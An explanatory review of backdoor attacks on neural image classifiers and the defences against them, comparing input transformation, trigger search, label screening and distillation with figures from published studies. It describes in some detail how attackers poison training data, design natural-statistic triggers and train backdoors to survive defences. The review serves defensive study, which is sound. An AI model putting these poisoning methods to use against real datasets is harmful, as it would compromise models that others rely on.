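# Defences against backdoored image classifiers: input transformation, trigger search and distillation compared

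## What is a backdoored image classifier, and what can a defender do about it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings (the weights) are set by training on thousands or millions of labelled pictures. A classifier is backdoored if somebody has tampered with its training or weights so that it labels ordinary pictures correctly but gives an answer the attacker chose (the target label) whenever a picture carries a particular mark (the trigger).

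The first backdoor attacks on image classifiers appeared in 2017, and *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences published from 2018 onwards. Someone who already has or uses a model that may be backdoored can choose from three families of defence. Transformation-based defences alter the picture before it reaches the model. Search-based defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, and distillation-based defences train a fresh model to imitate the suspect one on data that the defender trusts.

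### How a backdoor gets into a model

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what has become the standard example from 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs. They copied some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign in each copy, and changed the labels of the altered stop signs from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained a network on both the altered and unaltered photographs.

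Training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the network's outputs and the labels in the file. A stop sign with a yellow square on it differs from other stop signs only in the square, so the easiest way for the network to fit the false labels is to treat the square as decisive. Training on the unaltered pictures preserves the rest of its behaviour. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in one of the trained network's later layers that fired only when a patch was present.

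The resulting model averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and it labelled about nine in ten of the patched stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who tested this model on their own photographs would have had little reason to reject it, because those photographs would contain no yellow squares.

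An attacker needs very little access to plant a backdoor. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training data and can only add some files. About 50 poisoned pictures in a face collection of around 600,000 made a recogniser misidentify more than 90% of faces wearing a chosen pair of glasses as a person the attacker had picked. Attackers also have many opportunities to add files. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in an earlier survey also called *SoK*, point out that large datasets such as ImageNet are crowdsourced from untrusted sources, and that malicious files can escape human inspection.

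*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of supplier that a user may have to rely on, each giving an attacker more power than the last. A dataset supplier controls the images and labels but not the training. A cloud platform that trains the model for the user can alter both the data and the training procedure. The publisher of a finished model controls everything except what the user does with it afterwards. Such a publisher can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data, by editing the weights in the published file directly (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*).

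People who download a model often retrain its last layers for a new task, but this does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained their American network to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish pictures. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the patch.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

A backdoored model's clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered images, from classes other than the target, that it assigns to the target label.

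Suppose a toy test set has 50 photographs: 20 of stop signs, 20 of speed-limit signs and 10 of warning signs. The target label is "speed limit". If the model classifies 47 of the unpatched photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 47/50, or 94%. The yellow square is then pasted onto the 30 photographs that do not show speed-limit signs. If the model labels 27 of them "speed limit", the attack success rate is 27/30, or 90%.

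We leave out the 20 speed-limit signs because "speed limit" is already the right answer for them. If we patched them too and all 20 came out as "speed limit", the rate would rise to 47/50, or 94%, even though the backdoor had done no more damage. With those signs included, a model with no backdoor that classified every sign correctly would score 20/50, or 40%. On a test set with ten classes of equal size, it would score about 10%. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) drops the target class for this reason when scoring candidate triggers. The formula that Abbasi and colleagues give uses the whole test set, however, so two published rates are not always comparable.

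Both numbers have to be measured with the defence switched on. Even then, they don't show how many attacked images the model classifies correctly. Suppose a defence cuts the number of patched signs in the toy set that get the attacker's label from 27 to 3, but 12 of the others now get a third label that is also wrong. The attack success rate falls to 10%, yet the model reads only 15 of the 30 patched signs correctly. Li and colleagues describe the aim of such defences as correct predictions on both clean and attacked images, which is a stricter standard than a low attack success rate.

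### Four attacks that serve as yardsticks

Researchers who propose a defence usually try it on a handful of well-known attacks, and four of them recur.

BadNets, the attack in the traffic-sign example, covers a small part of the picture with a fixed, opaque pattern. The attacker gives the altered training pictures the target label.

The Blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, lays a second image faintly over the whole picture. Each new pixel is α times the overlay pixel plus (1 − α) times the original, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under an overlay pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. If α is small enough, the overlay is hard to notice.

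Refool, from Liu, Ma and colleagues, adds the reflection of another photograph to an image, as if it had been taken through a window. The reflection may be faint, out of focus or doubled (as by thick glass), and it varies from image to image.

Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced WaNet, an attack that bends the image very slightly rather than adding anything to it. The attacker draws random displacements on a coarse grid, smooths them into a map that covers the whole image, and uses that same map to shift the pixels of every triggered image.

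These attacks are old for the field but still in use. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses BadNets, Blended and WaNet as its three test cases. However, the same name can refer to different versions of an attack. "Blended" in that paper means a patch of 3 by 3 pixels mixed into the image at a weight of 0.2, whereas Chen and colleagues spread a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise across the entire image, so a defence that works against one version may not work against the other.

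Two distinctions among attacks matter for defence. One is whether the trigger is static, meaning the same pattern on every image, or sample-specific, meaning the pixel changes differ from image to image. The BadNets patch and the Blended overlay are static. WaNet is harder to classify. Its displacement map never changes, but the map moves pixels already in the image, so the resulting pixel changes differ for each image. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues list WaNet as dynamic (their word for sample-specific) and Refool as static. The Refool entry is debatable, since the original attack picks different reflections for different images. A defender needs to know whether a single pattern would work when pasted onto any image, and there is no obvious one for WaNet or the original Refool.

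Attacks also differ in whether they change labels. In changed-label poisoning, also called dirty-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures from other classes and relabels them as the target class, so anyone who inspects the data can see a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by putting the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class. The network then learns the trigger less strongly, because it can recognise a speed-limit sign without relying on a reflection added as the trigger. Some clean-label attacks therefore first damage the picture's natural features with small calculated changes to the pixels, so that the trigger becomes more useful than those features for classification. Li and colleagues note that clean-label attacks are stealthier but tend to be less effective. Refool in its original form is clean-label, while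 BadNets, Blended and WaNet change labels.

WaNet also requires more access than planting a few files, because Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker runs the training. The attacker applies the secret warp and the target label to about a tenth of the training pictures. Another fifth get other, random warps and keep their true labels, which teaches the network to react to the secret warp and ignore other distortions.

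These tests usually use pictures from a few public datasets. CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures of everyday objects, GTSRB is a German collection of traffic signs, and ImageNet is a far larger set of photographs. The figures below come from Li and colleagues and from Nguyen and Tran, who report different numbers of training images for GTSRB.

| Dataset | Classes | Usual image size (pixels) | Training images | Test images |
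|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 32 × 32 (after resizing) | 34,799 or 39,252 | 12,630 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |

Image size affects what a test of a defence can show. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels covers almost 1% of a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.02% of an ImageNet image. In the review by Abad, Krček and colleagues, more than 73% of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a still simpler set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet.

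### What the defender has to work with

Li and colleagues compare a backdoor attack to opening a door with a key. The door opens only if there is a lock (the backdoor in the model), the visitor brings a key (the trigger in the picture), and the key fits. A defender can interfere with any of these conditions, but the options depend on what the defender has access to. Somebody who controls the original training can also filter the training data or change the training procedure. A person who receives a finished model can't do either, and nearly 60% of the defences in the review by Abad, Krček and colleagues are for use after training.

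Some defenders can only query the model, for instance through a paid online service. They send a picture and get back a label, or sometimes a list of probabilities. They cannot inspect or change the weights, but they can alter the picture before sending it. In a transformation-based defence, the user flips, crops or blurs the picture, or has a generative model rebuild it. This relies on the trigger being fragile enough to be disabled by a change that leaves the object recognisable. The defence has to run on every picture, including clean ones, so any harm it does to clean accuracy is permanent.

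A defender who has downloaded the model file can do more. They can use the weights to calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the model's output, and a few clean images, even far too few to train a classifier, to check whether a suspected trigger works on more than one picture. Abad, Krček and colleagues describe access to some clean held-out data as a standard assumption in the field. Search-based defences usually rely on both the weights and the clean images. For each class, the defender looks for a small change that would push every clean image into that class, and becomes suspicious if one class needs a much smaller change than the others. These defences assume that the trigger is a compact shortcut to the target label and that optimisation can find it. Most of the search methods that Li and colleagues cover need the weights, but a few reconstruct triggers from the model's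 outputs alone.

In the third position, an organisation has a trusted dataset large enough to train on. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) explains that it might still want to use the suspect model, because that model learned from a much larger collection of unverified pictures, and a student that imitates it can end up more accurate than a model trained on the trusted pictures alone. Distillation-based defences use the suspect model as the teacher and show the student only trusted images. They assume that the trigger is absent from these images, so the teacher never displays its bad behaviour to the student. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) states the same condition in terms of support, the set of inputs that a data distribution produces: the student learns only from the support of the trusted data, and an artificial patch lies outside it.

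These positions overlap. A defender who has the weights can also alter images before classifying them, and one who also has a large trusted dataset can do all three things. None of these defenders knows in advance what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one, so choosing a defence partly means guessing what kind of trigger the attacker used. The guess is hardest to get right when the trigger is an ordinary property of photographs, such as high contrast, which some of the trusted images will also have.

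## What is a trigger tied to natural image statistics?

A natural-statistic trigger is a measurable property, chosen by the attacker, that some clean images already have. For example, photographs taken in hard sunlight have more contrast than those taken in fog, and a model can learn to give every high-contrast picture the same label. With BadNets, Blended, Refool and WaNet, the attacker instead makes a trigger and puts it into images.

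INK is the clearest example. Its attacker does not alter the defender's trusted images, so Liu and colleagues looked for a trigger that those images would contain anyway.

### How INK measures contrast

INK's trigger is a grey-level variance above a threshold. Variance measures how widely pixel values spread around their average, which makes it a simple measure of contrast. To compute it, average the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one grey value G, then average the grey values over the whole image to get E. For an image with n pixels, the variance is

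S = [(G₁ − E)² + (G₂ − E)² + … + (Gₙ − E)²] / (n − 1)

Liu and colleagues multiply S by a constant (100 in their experiments), which only changes the scale. The image carries the trigger if the result reaches the threshold.

For example, a four-pixel image might have grey values of 85, 85, 115 and 115, where the first pixel's 85 is the average of its red (100), green (80) and blue (75) values. The average grey value is 100 and every pixel lies 15 away from it, so the squared distances add up to 4 × 225 = 900, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 300. Doubling each pixel's distance from the average stretches the contrast. The grey values become 70, 70, 130 and 130, the squared distances add up to 3,600, and the variance is 1,200. With a threshold of 1,000 (and no multiplying constant), only the stretched image carries the trigger.

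Shuffling the four pixels would not change the variance, so this trigger has no shape or position. It is also sample-specific, because the change needed to reach the threshold differs from image to image. A foggy scene needs a lot of stretching, while a sunlit one may need none. The first property will matter for transformations, and the second for trigger search.

The model learns to output the target label when the image's variance is above the attacker's threshold, whatever the image shows, and to classify the image as usual otherwise. The training data doesn't include the variance formula, so the model has to learn an internal measure that rises with contrast and fits the labels. The boundary it learns may therefore not match the attacker's threshold exactly.

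INK has two versions. INK-I changes only the training labels, while INK-L edits pixels and leaves the labels correct. Both make high variance correlate with the target label in the training data.

Liu and colleagues compared INK-I with WaNet and LIRA when no defence was active. LIRA is an attack that optimises a barely visible change for each image while the attacker trains the model. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in per cent. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are common network designs.

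| Dataset and model | WaNet | LIRA | INK-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.8 / 98.6 | 86.2 / 95.2 | 85.7 / 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.9 / 99.2 | 85.7 / 98.5 | 85.1 / 98.3 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 96.4 / 95.9 | 96.2 / 98.7 | 96.0 / 96.2 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 96.2 / 96.3 | 96.0 / 99.0 | 96.0 / 97.5 |

WaNet, LIRA and INK-I all average about 98% success, so these figures give no reason to prefer one. However, INK-I requires much less of the attacker, who needs false labels on about 1% of the images, whereas WaNet and LIRA require control of the training. INK-L averaged 99.0% success.

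This comparison doesn't include an honestly trained model. Liu and colleagues did include one when they repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a related statistic, the variance divided by the average brightness. The honestly trained model reached 85.7% clean accuracy, and the INK-I model reached 85.4% with an attack success rate of 98.7%.

### Other triggers that occur in clean data

Triggers like INK's differ in whether a fixed formula can compute them from the pixels and whether clean images already contain them. A trigger is a statistic in the strict sense only if both are true. If only the second is true, the trigger still has support in clean images.

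In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, Rong, Yu and colleagues (2024) computed a randomly weighted sum of the pixel values in a small square at the bottom right of each image. The trigger was a sum in the top 5%. They changed only the labels, and used "clean-image" to mean that the training images stay untouched. Most later work follows this definition, but Liu and colleagues use the term for any attack whose trigger people can't see, which includes WaNet. Rong's definition excludes it.

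*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* introduces DAR (Discover-and-Relabel), which searches for a common pattern instead of fixing a formula like variance in advance. DAR looks at one part of each image. In the spatial version this is a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a corner. In the frequency version it is the low-frequency content, the broad areas of light and dark that remain when you blur away the detail. Among the extracted parts, DAR picks the one in the most crowded spot, meaning the part p\* that has a chosen share of the images within the smallest distance t. The rule is then

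R(x) = 1 if d(φ(x), p\*) < t, and 0 otherwise

where φ(x) is the part extracted from image x and d is a distance.

Suppose each extracted part were a single number, and five images had the values 10, 11, 12, 40 and 90. A range centred on 11 needs a radius of only 1 to cover three of the five images. A range centred on 10 or 12 needs a radius of 2, and one centred on 40 needs 29. So 11 becomes p\*. In real images, p\* is presumably something like a plain white or dark corner. The regularities are stable enough to appear in small samples. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, DAR searched 0.43% of the images and found rules that covered 5.3% of the whole set in the spatial version and 3.1% in the frequency version, against targets of 5% and 3%.

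DAR also poisons only the labels. On ImageNet, with 1% of the images relabelled, the frequency version reached 99.7% attack success and the spatial version 70.2%. With 5% relabelled, both exceeded 99.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.7% for the frequency version and 67.2% for the spatial version.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces hand-written formulas with a trained generative network. Its attack, GCB, trains the network to find a variation, such as background colour, that splits the pictures within each class into two easily separated groups. The variation is meant to exist in the training data, be easy to learn and be unrelated to the class. On CIFAR-10, GCB reached 97.9% success with false labels on 0.5% of the images outside the target class, and clean accuracy fell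 by less than one point. However, these tests gave the attacker's generator the true class of every image it altered.

Everyday objects can also serve as triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two public image collections for objects that often appear beside other objects. They represented each collection as a network in which the link between two objects counts the pictures containing both, then looked for well-connected objects. They found jeans and chain-link fences as possible triggers in ImageNet, and wheels and chairs in Open Images, which lists every object in a picture. They then poisoned the dataset by relabelling pictures that contained the trigger object, without editing any images. On Open Images, the backdoored models averaged a 68% attack success rate and 72% clean accuracy, compared with 79% clean accuracy without a backdoor.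 The attack was much weaker than INK, and poisoned pictures made up a fifth of the training data.

Colour shifts are harder to categorise. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* lists colour-space triggers among those that an attacker imposes from outside, but the model receives only the resulting image, not the change that produced it. If a slight orange tint makes a picture look like one taken under a lamp, clean data may well contain pictures with the same colours. It probably contains none with a strong purple cast.

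An attack that changes only the training labels can still use an artificial trigger. FLIP, by Jha, Hayase and Oh, changes labels so that training on the unmodified images imitates training on images with such a trigger. The trigger can be a faint wave pattern over the whole image or a small patch, and neither has to appear in the training set.

| Trigger | Computed from pixels by a fixed formula? | Carried by some clean images? |
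|---|---|---|
| INK (variance) | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum of a corner | Yes | Yes |
| DAR (distance to a common patch or low-frequency pattern) | Yes, once the pattern is chosen | Yes |
| GCB (learned variation) | No, a trained network scores it | Approximately |
| Everyday object | No | Yes |
| Colour shift | The shift is an operation, not a property | Depends on the shift |
| FLIP (wave or patch) | Yes | Not required |

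### Can a defender tell a trigger from a feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", which is one of ImageNet's classes. The model learned from unpoisoned pictures that this object decides the label, and anyone can exploit that. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the ball would count as a backdoor under most definitions.

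They also created such a trigger deliberately by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, leaving the labels unchanged. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else.

A training set might contain many pictures of cats in hats because a photographer liked dressing up cats, or because an attacker edited the pictures. If the editing is good enough, the files could be exactly the same in both cases. A program that looks only at the files must then give the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about clean data or about the attack.

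Existing defences make such assumptions, often without stating them. Some assume that poisoned and clean images form separate groups inside the network, and others assume that the trigger is small. A method by Jin and colleagues assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows what a defence assumes can try to violate that assumption.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different one, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They treat a feature as any yes-or-no question about an image, such as "does it have cat ears?" Its support is the set of training images for which the answer is yes. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other images that have it. The output here is a margin, which measures how firmly the model prefers the label in the file. The strength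 of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. A few extra pictures of a rare dog breed help a lot with that breed, while extra pictures containing grass barely matter. The assumption is that, among features with the same number of supporting images, the trigger has the greatest strength by some margin, measured when a set fraction of those images is in the training set.

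To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 small models on random halves of the poisoned data and used them to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the output on every other image. Poisoned images should strongly raise the output on one another, because training on any of them reinforces the same false rule. The detector therefore looks for a group of images with unusually high mutual influence. An exact search is infeasible, so it starts from random groups and swaps images in and out as long as the total influence increases, repeating this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Images that appear in many of the final groups get high scores, and the defender deletes the top 10% and retrains.

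They tested the detector on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, made with the BadNets method or with a clean-label method. Before the defence, the models classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered images correctly. Afterwards, they classified between 83.1% and 85.1% correctly, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In the setting with the largest number of strongly poisoned images, the defender deleted 20%. The method by Jin and colleagues did better in six of the eight settings but fell to 71.3% in one, so the new detector's main advantage was its consistency, though training 100,000 models is a lot of computation for that benefit.

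None of the eight attacks used a natural feature, so whether the assumption would hold for a variance trigger can only be inferred. It probably would for INK-I. If the attacker relabels a high-contrast truck "airplane", a model that has seen no other relabelled high-contrast images will still classify it as a truck. After several hundred such images, the model classifies it as an airplane, and only the contrast explains the change. Few legitimate features with the same number of supporting images are likely to change the output as much.

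The detector could still miss the trigger. If an attack succeeds, the output must climb steeply somewhere between no triggered images and all of them, but the detector measures the slope only where about half are present. In one of the eight settings, with 5% of the data poisoned, models trained on half the data had already learned the trigger, so one more example added almost nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues measured how well strength separated poisoned from clean images with AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores above a random clean one (50% is guessing). It was 60.9% in this setting and at least 97% in the other seven. Training on random subsets of 30% instead of halves raised the 60.9% to 99.3%, but a defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned would have to try several subset sizes.

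Image variance is also continuous, whereas a patch is either present or absent. An image just under the variance threshold looks much like one just over it but keeps its true label. Groups that differ from the true group by a few images near the threshold would therefore be nearly as strong, and the detector might return only an approximation of the true group.

A feature like the tennis ball poses a deeper problem. The images containing it are correctly labelled, so a detector that found it would delete good data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's would make a better trigger, so there is no reason to flag the attacker's first. This position is consistent, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to remove an attack while keeping correctly labelled images of rare dogs.

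### Screening the training labels

Label-only poisoning leaves a false label on nearly every image it uses. Unlike the labels on the cats in hats, the label "airplane" on a truck is implausible, and anyone who knows what trucks look like has the outside knowledge that the argument requires.

People can't inspect a million labels, so a program has to check whether each label matches its image. A common approach is to represent each image by its features, a list of numbers taken from inside a network, and find the images with the most similar features. If 17 of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, its disagreement score is 0.85, and the defender might delete every image that scores above 0.5.

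The results depend heavily on which network supplies the features. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) ran this check against FLIP on CIFAR-10, where the attacker had changed 3% of the labels, mostly from "dog" to "cat". The AUROC was 54.6%, barely better than guessing, with features from the model trained on those labels, and 96.7% with features from DINOv2, a public network not trained on them. The poisoned model had learned to treat the relabelled dogs as cats, so their neighbours were cats too. To confirm this, they trained the same network on clean labels, and the AUROC rose to 99.5%.

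A good detection score didn't always mean a safer model. Dey and Islam retrained on the data each check kept and then measured attack success. Their preferred check compares an image with the average features of each class. Another check, Confident Learning, had a higher detection score on two of the four class pairs they tried, but on dogs relabelled as cats it left 2.6 times as much attack success. On trucks relabelled as deer, the preferred check removed the backdoor after deleting 6% of the data. SPECTRE, the defence recommended in the FLIP paper, deleted 20% and did slightly worse on both clean accuracy and attack success. On the other three pairs, about a quarter of the attack survived the preferred check. That check was also the first to fail when the attacker knew which checks the defender might use.

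These results are for FLIP, and INK-I may be easier to defend against. FLIP picks individual images whose false labels teach the trigger well, and in these tests most of its label changes were between two chosen classes. INK-I relabels every image above the threshold, so more of its false labels should be obvious. But the images it mislabels come from many classes, so a defender looking for images of one particular class labelled as another would find little. Rong and colleagues found a similar spread with their corner score, which mislabelled images from all the other classes in roughly random proportions.

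Object triggers are harder still, because a picture of a guitar and a pair of jeans may have several reasonable labels. Wenger and colleagues tried Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers among a trained model's features. It flagged about 65% of the poisoned images, but retraining without them reduced attack success by only 4% on average. Activation Clustering, which groups images by their features, found about 10% of the poisoned images.

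Label checks have nothing to catch in INK-L, which keeps the labels correct.

### Screening by statistic

A defender who suspects that high variance is the trigger can sort the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by variance and check the labels of the top 500. If variance were unrelated to class, each of the ten classes would supply about 50 of them. INK-I relabels every image in the top 1% by variance, so all 500 have the target label. INK-L should leave a similar imbalance because it also links high variance to one class. Some classes naturally have higher variance than others, so the defender needs trusted data to know what imbalance is normal.

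Liu and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply that variance is only one choice. Defenders can't sort images by a formula they don't know, and an attacker could instead use a property of the image's frequencies, measure a few chosen locations rather than the whole picture, or combine several statistics.

They suggest this without testing those variants, but other attacks support it. The frequency version of DAR uses low frequencies, and the corner score of Rong and colleagues is a local statistic. A defender cannot test thousands of statistics and treat every imbalance as an attack, because an unpoisoned dataset will also have many links between simple image properties and classes. For example, aircraft often appear against plain sky.

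The reply is weaker against label checks, because a defender can run them without knowing the statistic. A truck labelled "airplane" is mislabelled whether an attacker chose it for its high contrast or its low frequencies. A defender could also run the label check first and then look for what the suspicious images have in common. If they share a target label and sit at one end of some statistic, that is stronger evidence of an attack than a few scattered mistakes would be. None of these studies tests this two-step procedure, so how well it would work is unknown.

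### Clean images that set off the backdoor

Someone who receives only the finished model can't inspect the training labels, but they may still notice the backdoor activating on clean images, because some of those images contain the natural-statistic trigger. In tests by Rong and colleagues, one model assigned the target label to 89.9% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images that had the trigger and came from classes other than the target. The rate was only 48.2% for images that the researchers had edited to carry the trigger.

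By a rough calculation, INK-I could lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 0.8 points. If the threshold marks the top 1% of training images, it should mark about 100 of the 10,000 test images, perhaps 90 of them outside the target class. A model with 86% clean accuracy would normally classify about 77 of those correctly, and the estimate assumes that the backdoor makes it misclassify them all. Liu and colleagues measured a drop of 0.3 points with a related statistic, which suggests that the learned rule doesn't capture every such image, though so small a difference could also be noise between training runs.

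A user can learn little from a drop of that size, but might learn more from how the errors cluster. With a trusted test set, they can check whether an unusual number of the model's mistakes have the same wrong label and similar contrast. Ordinary errors should be more scattered. The user still has to guess which statistic to look at, but here they can start by looking at a short list of misclassified images.

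Accidental activation also limits the attacker's choice of trigger. Wenger and colleagues excluded hands, eyes and people from their candidates because they appear in too many images. Xu and colleagues found that the earlier label-only attacks they tested reduced clean accuracy more as the share of false labels rose, so they designed GCB to work with fewer false labels. At its lowest setting, GCB relabels 0.1% of the images outside the target class. If the trigger is equally rare in the test set, only about nine clean CIFAR-10 test images would activate the backdoor.

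## Do flips, crops, resizing and noise disable a trigger?

Flips, crops, resizing and noise often disable a trigger that is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. A trigger based on the overall contrast of an image survives most of these transformations, because they move or disturb pixels without greatly narrowing the spread of pixel values.

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic form of a transformation-based defence. The user applies a transformation T, such as a flip or a change of size, to an image x and classifies T(x) instead of x. The user doesn't need to know where the trigger is, because T changes the whole image, including the trigger.

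### Shrinking and padding

To find out how exact a trigger has to be, Li and colleagues trained BadNets models on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner. The attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50% when they moved the square by two or three pixels. Darkening the grey pixels also cut the rate sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

Their main defence, ShrinkPad, makes use of this sensitivity. With a shrinking size of 4 pixels, it works as follows on a CIFAR-10 image:

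1. Shrink the image from 32 by 32 pixels to 28 by 28, averaging neighbouring pixels to get the new values.
2. Place the smaller image at random in a black frame of 32 by 32 pixels. There are 5 × 5 = 25 possible positions.
3. Classify the result.

The first step leaves the square about 2.6 pixels wide, with blurred edges. The second step puts it back in the corner in only one of the 25 positions.

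The table gives attack success rates in per cent for a ResNet-34 network. "Blended" here means the same small square mixed into the image at a weight of 0.2. The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger, so flipping the image has no effect on it. The last column gives the rates for attackers who prepared for the defence.

| Attack | No defence | Left-right flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels, prepared attacker |
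|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Blended | 100 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 | 99.5 |
| Label-consistent | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 | 98.7 |

Flipping images reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. Shrinking them by 4 pixels reduced it by 2.5 to 4.3 points across the two networks tested.

Noise was a much worse defence. When Li and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), the BadNets model's clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the attack still succeeded every time. With random contrast changes of up to 40%, all three attacks still had success rates above 96%. Neither transformation moves the trigger, so they recommend spatial transformations instead.

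A defender who also has the weights can combine transformations with some retraining. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried 71 transformations in *DeepSweep* and shortlisted six. They used some to alter clean images for a short round of retraining, which weakens the backdoor, and others to alter each incoming image, which disturbs the trigger. This greatly reduced the success of eight attacks. However, they excluded triggers that are ordinary features of a scene, such as green cars, because they considered these fundamentally different.

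### Training the backdoor to survive

The prepared attackers in the table randomly flipped, shrank and padded their poisoned images during training, so the network learned to react to the trigger in many positions and sizes. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the study, notes that this is easy once the attacker knows the user's transformation. An attacker who doesn't know it can train on a range of common ones.

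The user can respond by shrinking the image further. Attack success fell steeply once the shrinkage exceeded the 4 pixels the attacker had trained for. But the user doesn't know that limit, and more shrinkage is likely to reduce clean accuracy further.

Some attackers will prepare in this way even if they expect no defence. A sticker on a real sign appears at different sizes and angles as a camera approaches, so a trigger that works in only one position is of little use outdoors. Li and colleagues photographed printed CIFAR-10 images from near and far. In all the pictures they show, the ordinary BadNets trigger failed and the prepared version worked.

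ShrinkPad could also create a new trigger. If the attacker shrinks and pads only the poisoned images, the network may learn to associate black edges with the target label, and the defence would then activate the backdoor. Li and colleagues therefore also transformed the clean training images when they tested prepared attacks, so that black edges could not account for the results.

### Detecting a trigger from changes in the prediction

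A defender can apply several transformations to the same image and compare the predictions, instead of relying on one transformation to disable the trigger. Three detectors do this, each looking for a different sign of a backdoor.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, mix the incoming image with other pictures. If a clean image of a dog is mixed with a ship, a truck and a frog, the predictions should vary. If the image carries a patch that forces the label "horse", the patch usually remains visible in the mixtures and the model keeps answering "horse". For each mixture, STRIP takes the probabilities y₁, y₂, … that the model gives to the classes and calculates their entropy:

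H = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + y₂ log₂ y₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one class, and 2 if it divides its probability equally among four. STRIP averages the entropy over all the mixtures, typically 100, and rejects images with a low average. The defender runs clean images through the same procedure and sets the cut-off so that it rejects, for example, 1% of them.

At that setting, STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered images in each of its main tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It also detected a faint Hello Kitty overlay that covered the whole image. But Gao and colleagues designed it for triggers that work on any image. When they trained a backdoor that worked only on certain classes, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped, and they concluded that a defender without examples of triggered images would probably miss the backdoor.

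*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all of an image's pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at maximum brightness. It scores the image by the share of these five versions that keep the label given to the original image. A high score suggests a trigger, because in the paper's tests brightening usually changed the label of a clean image but not of a triggered one. The method needs only the predicted label and took about 5% longer than ordinary classification when the model processed the versions together.

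On CIFAR-10, STRIP and SCALE-UP both detected BadNets well, with AUROCs of 98.9% and 97.1%. On WaNet, STRIP scored 47.5%, no better than guessing, while SCALE-UP scored 92.5% using 100 clean images per class. Guo and colleagues also built an attack against SCALE-UP, their own method, by training the model to give brightened triggered images their true labels. This reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC to 46.7%, but it made the backdoor so fragile that a little random noise disabled it.

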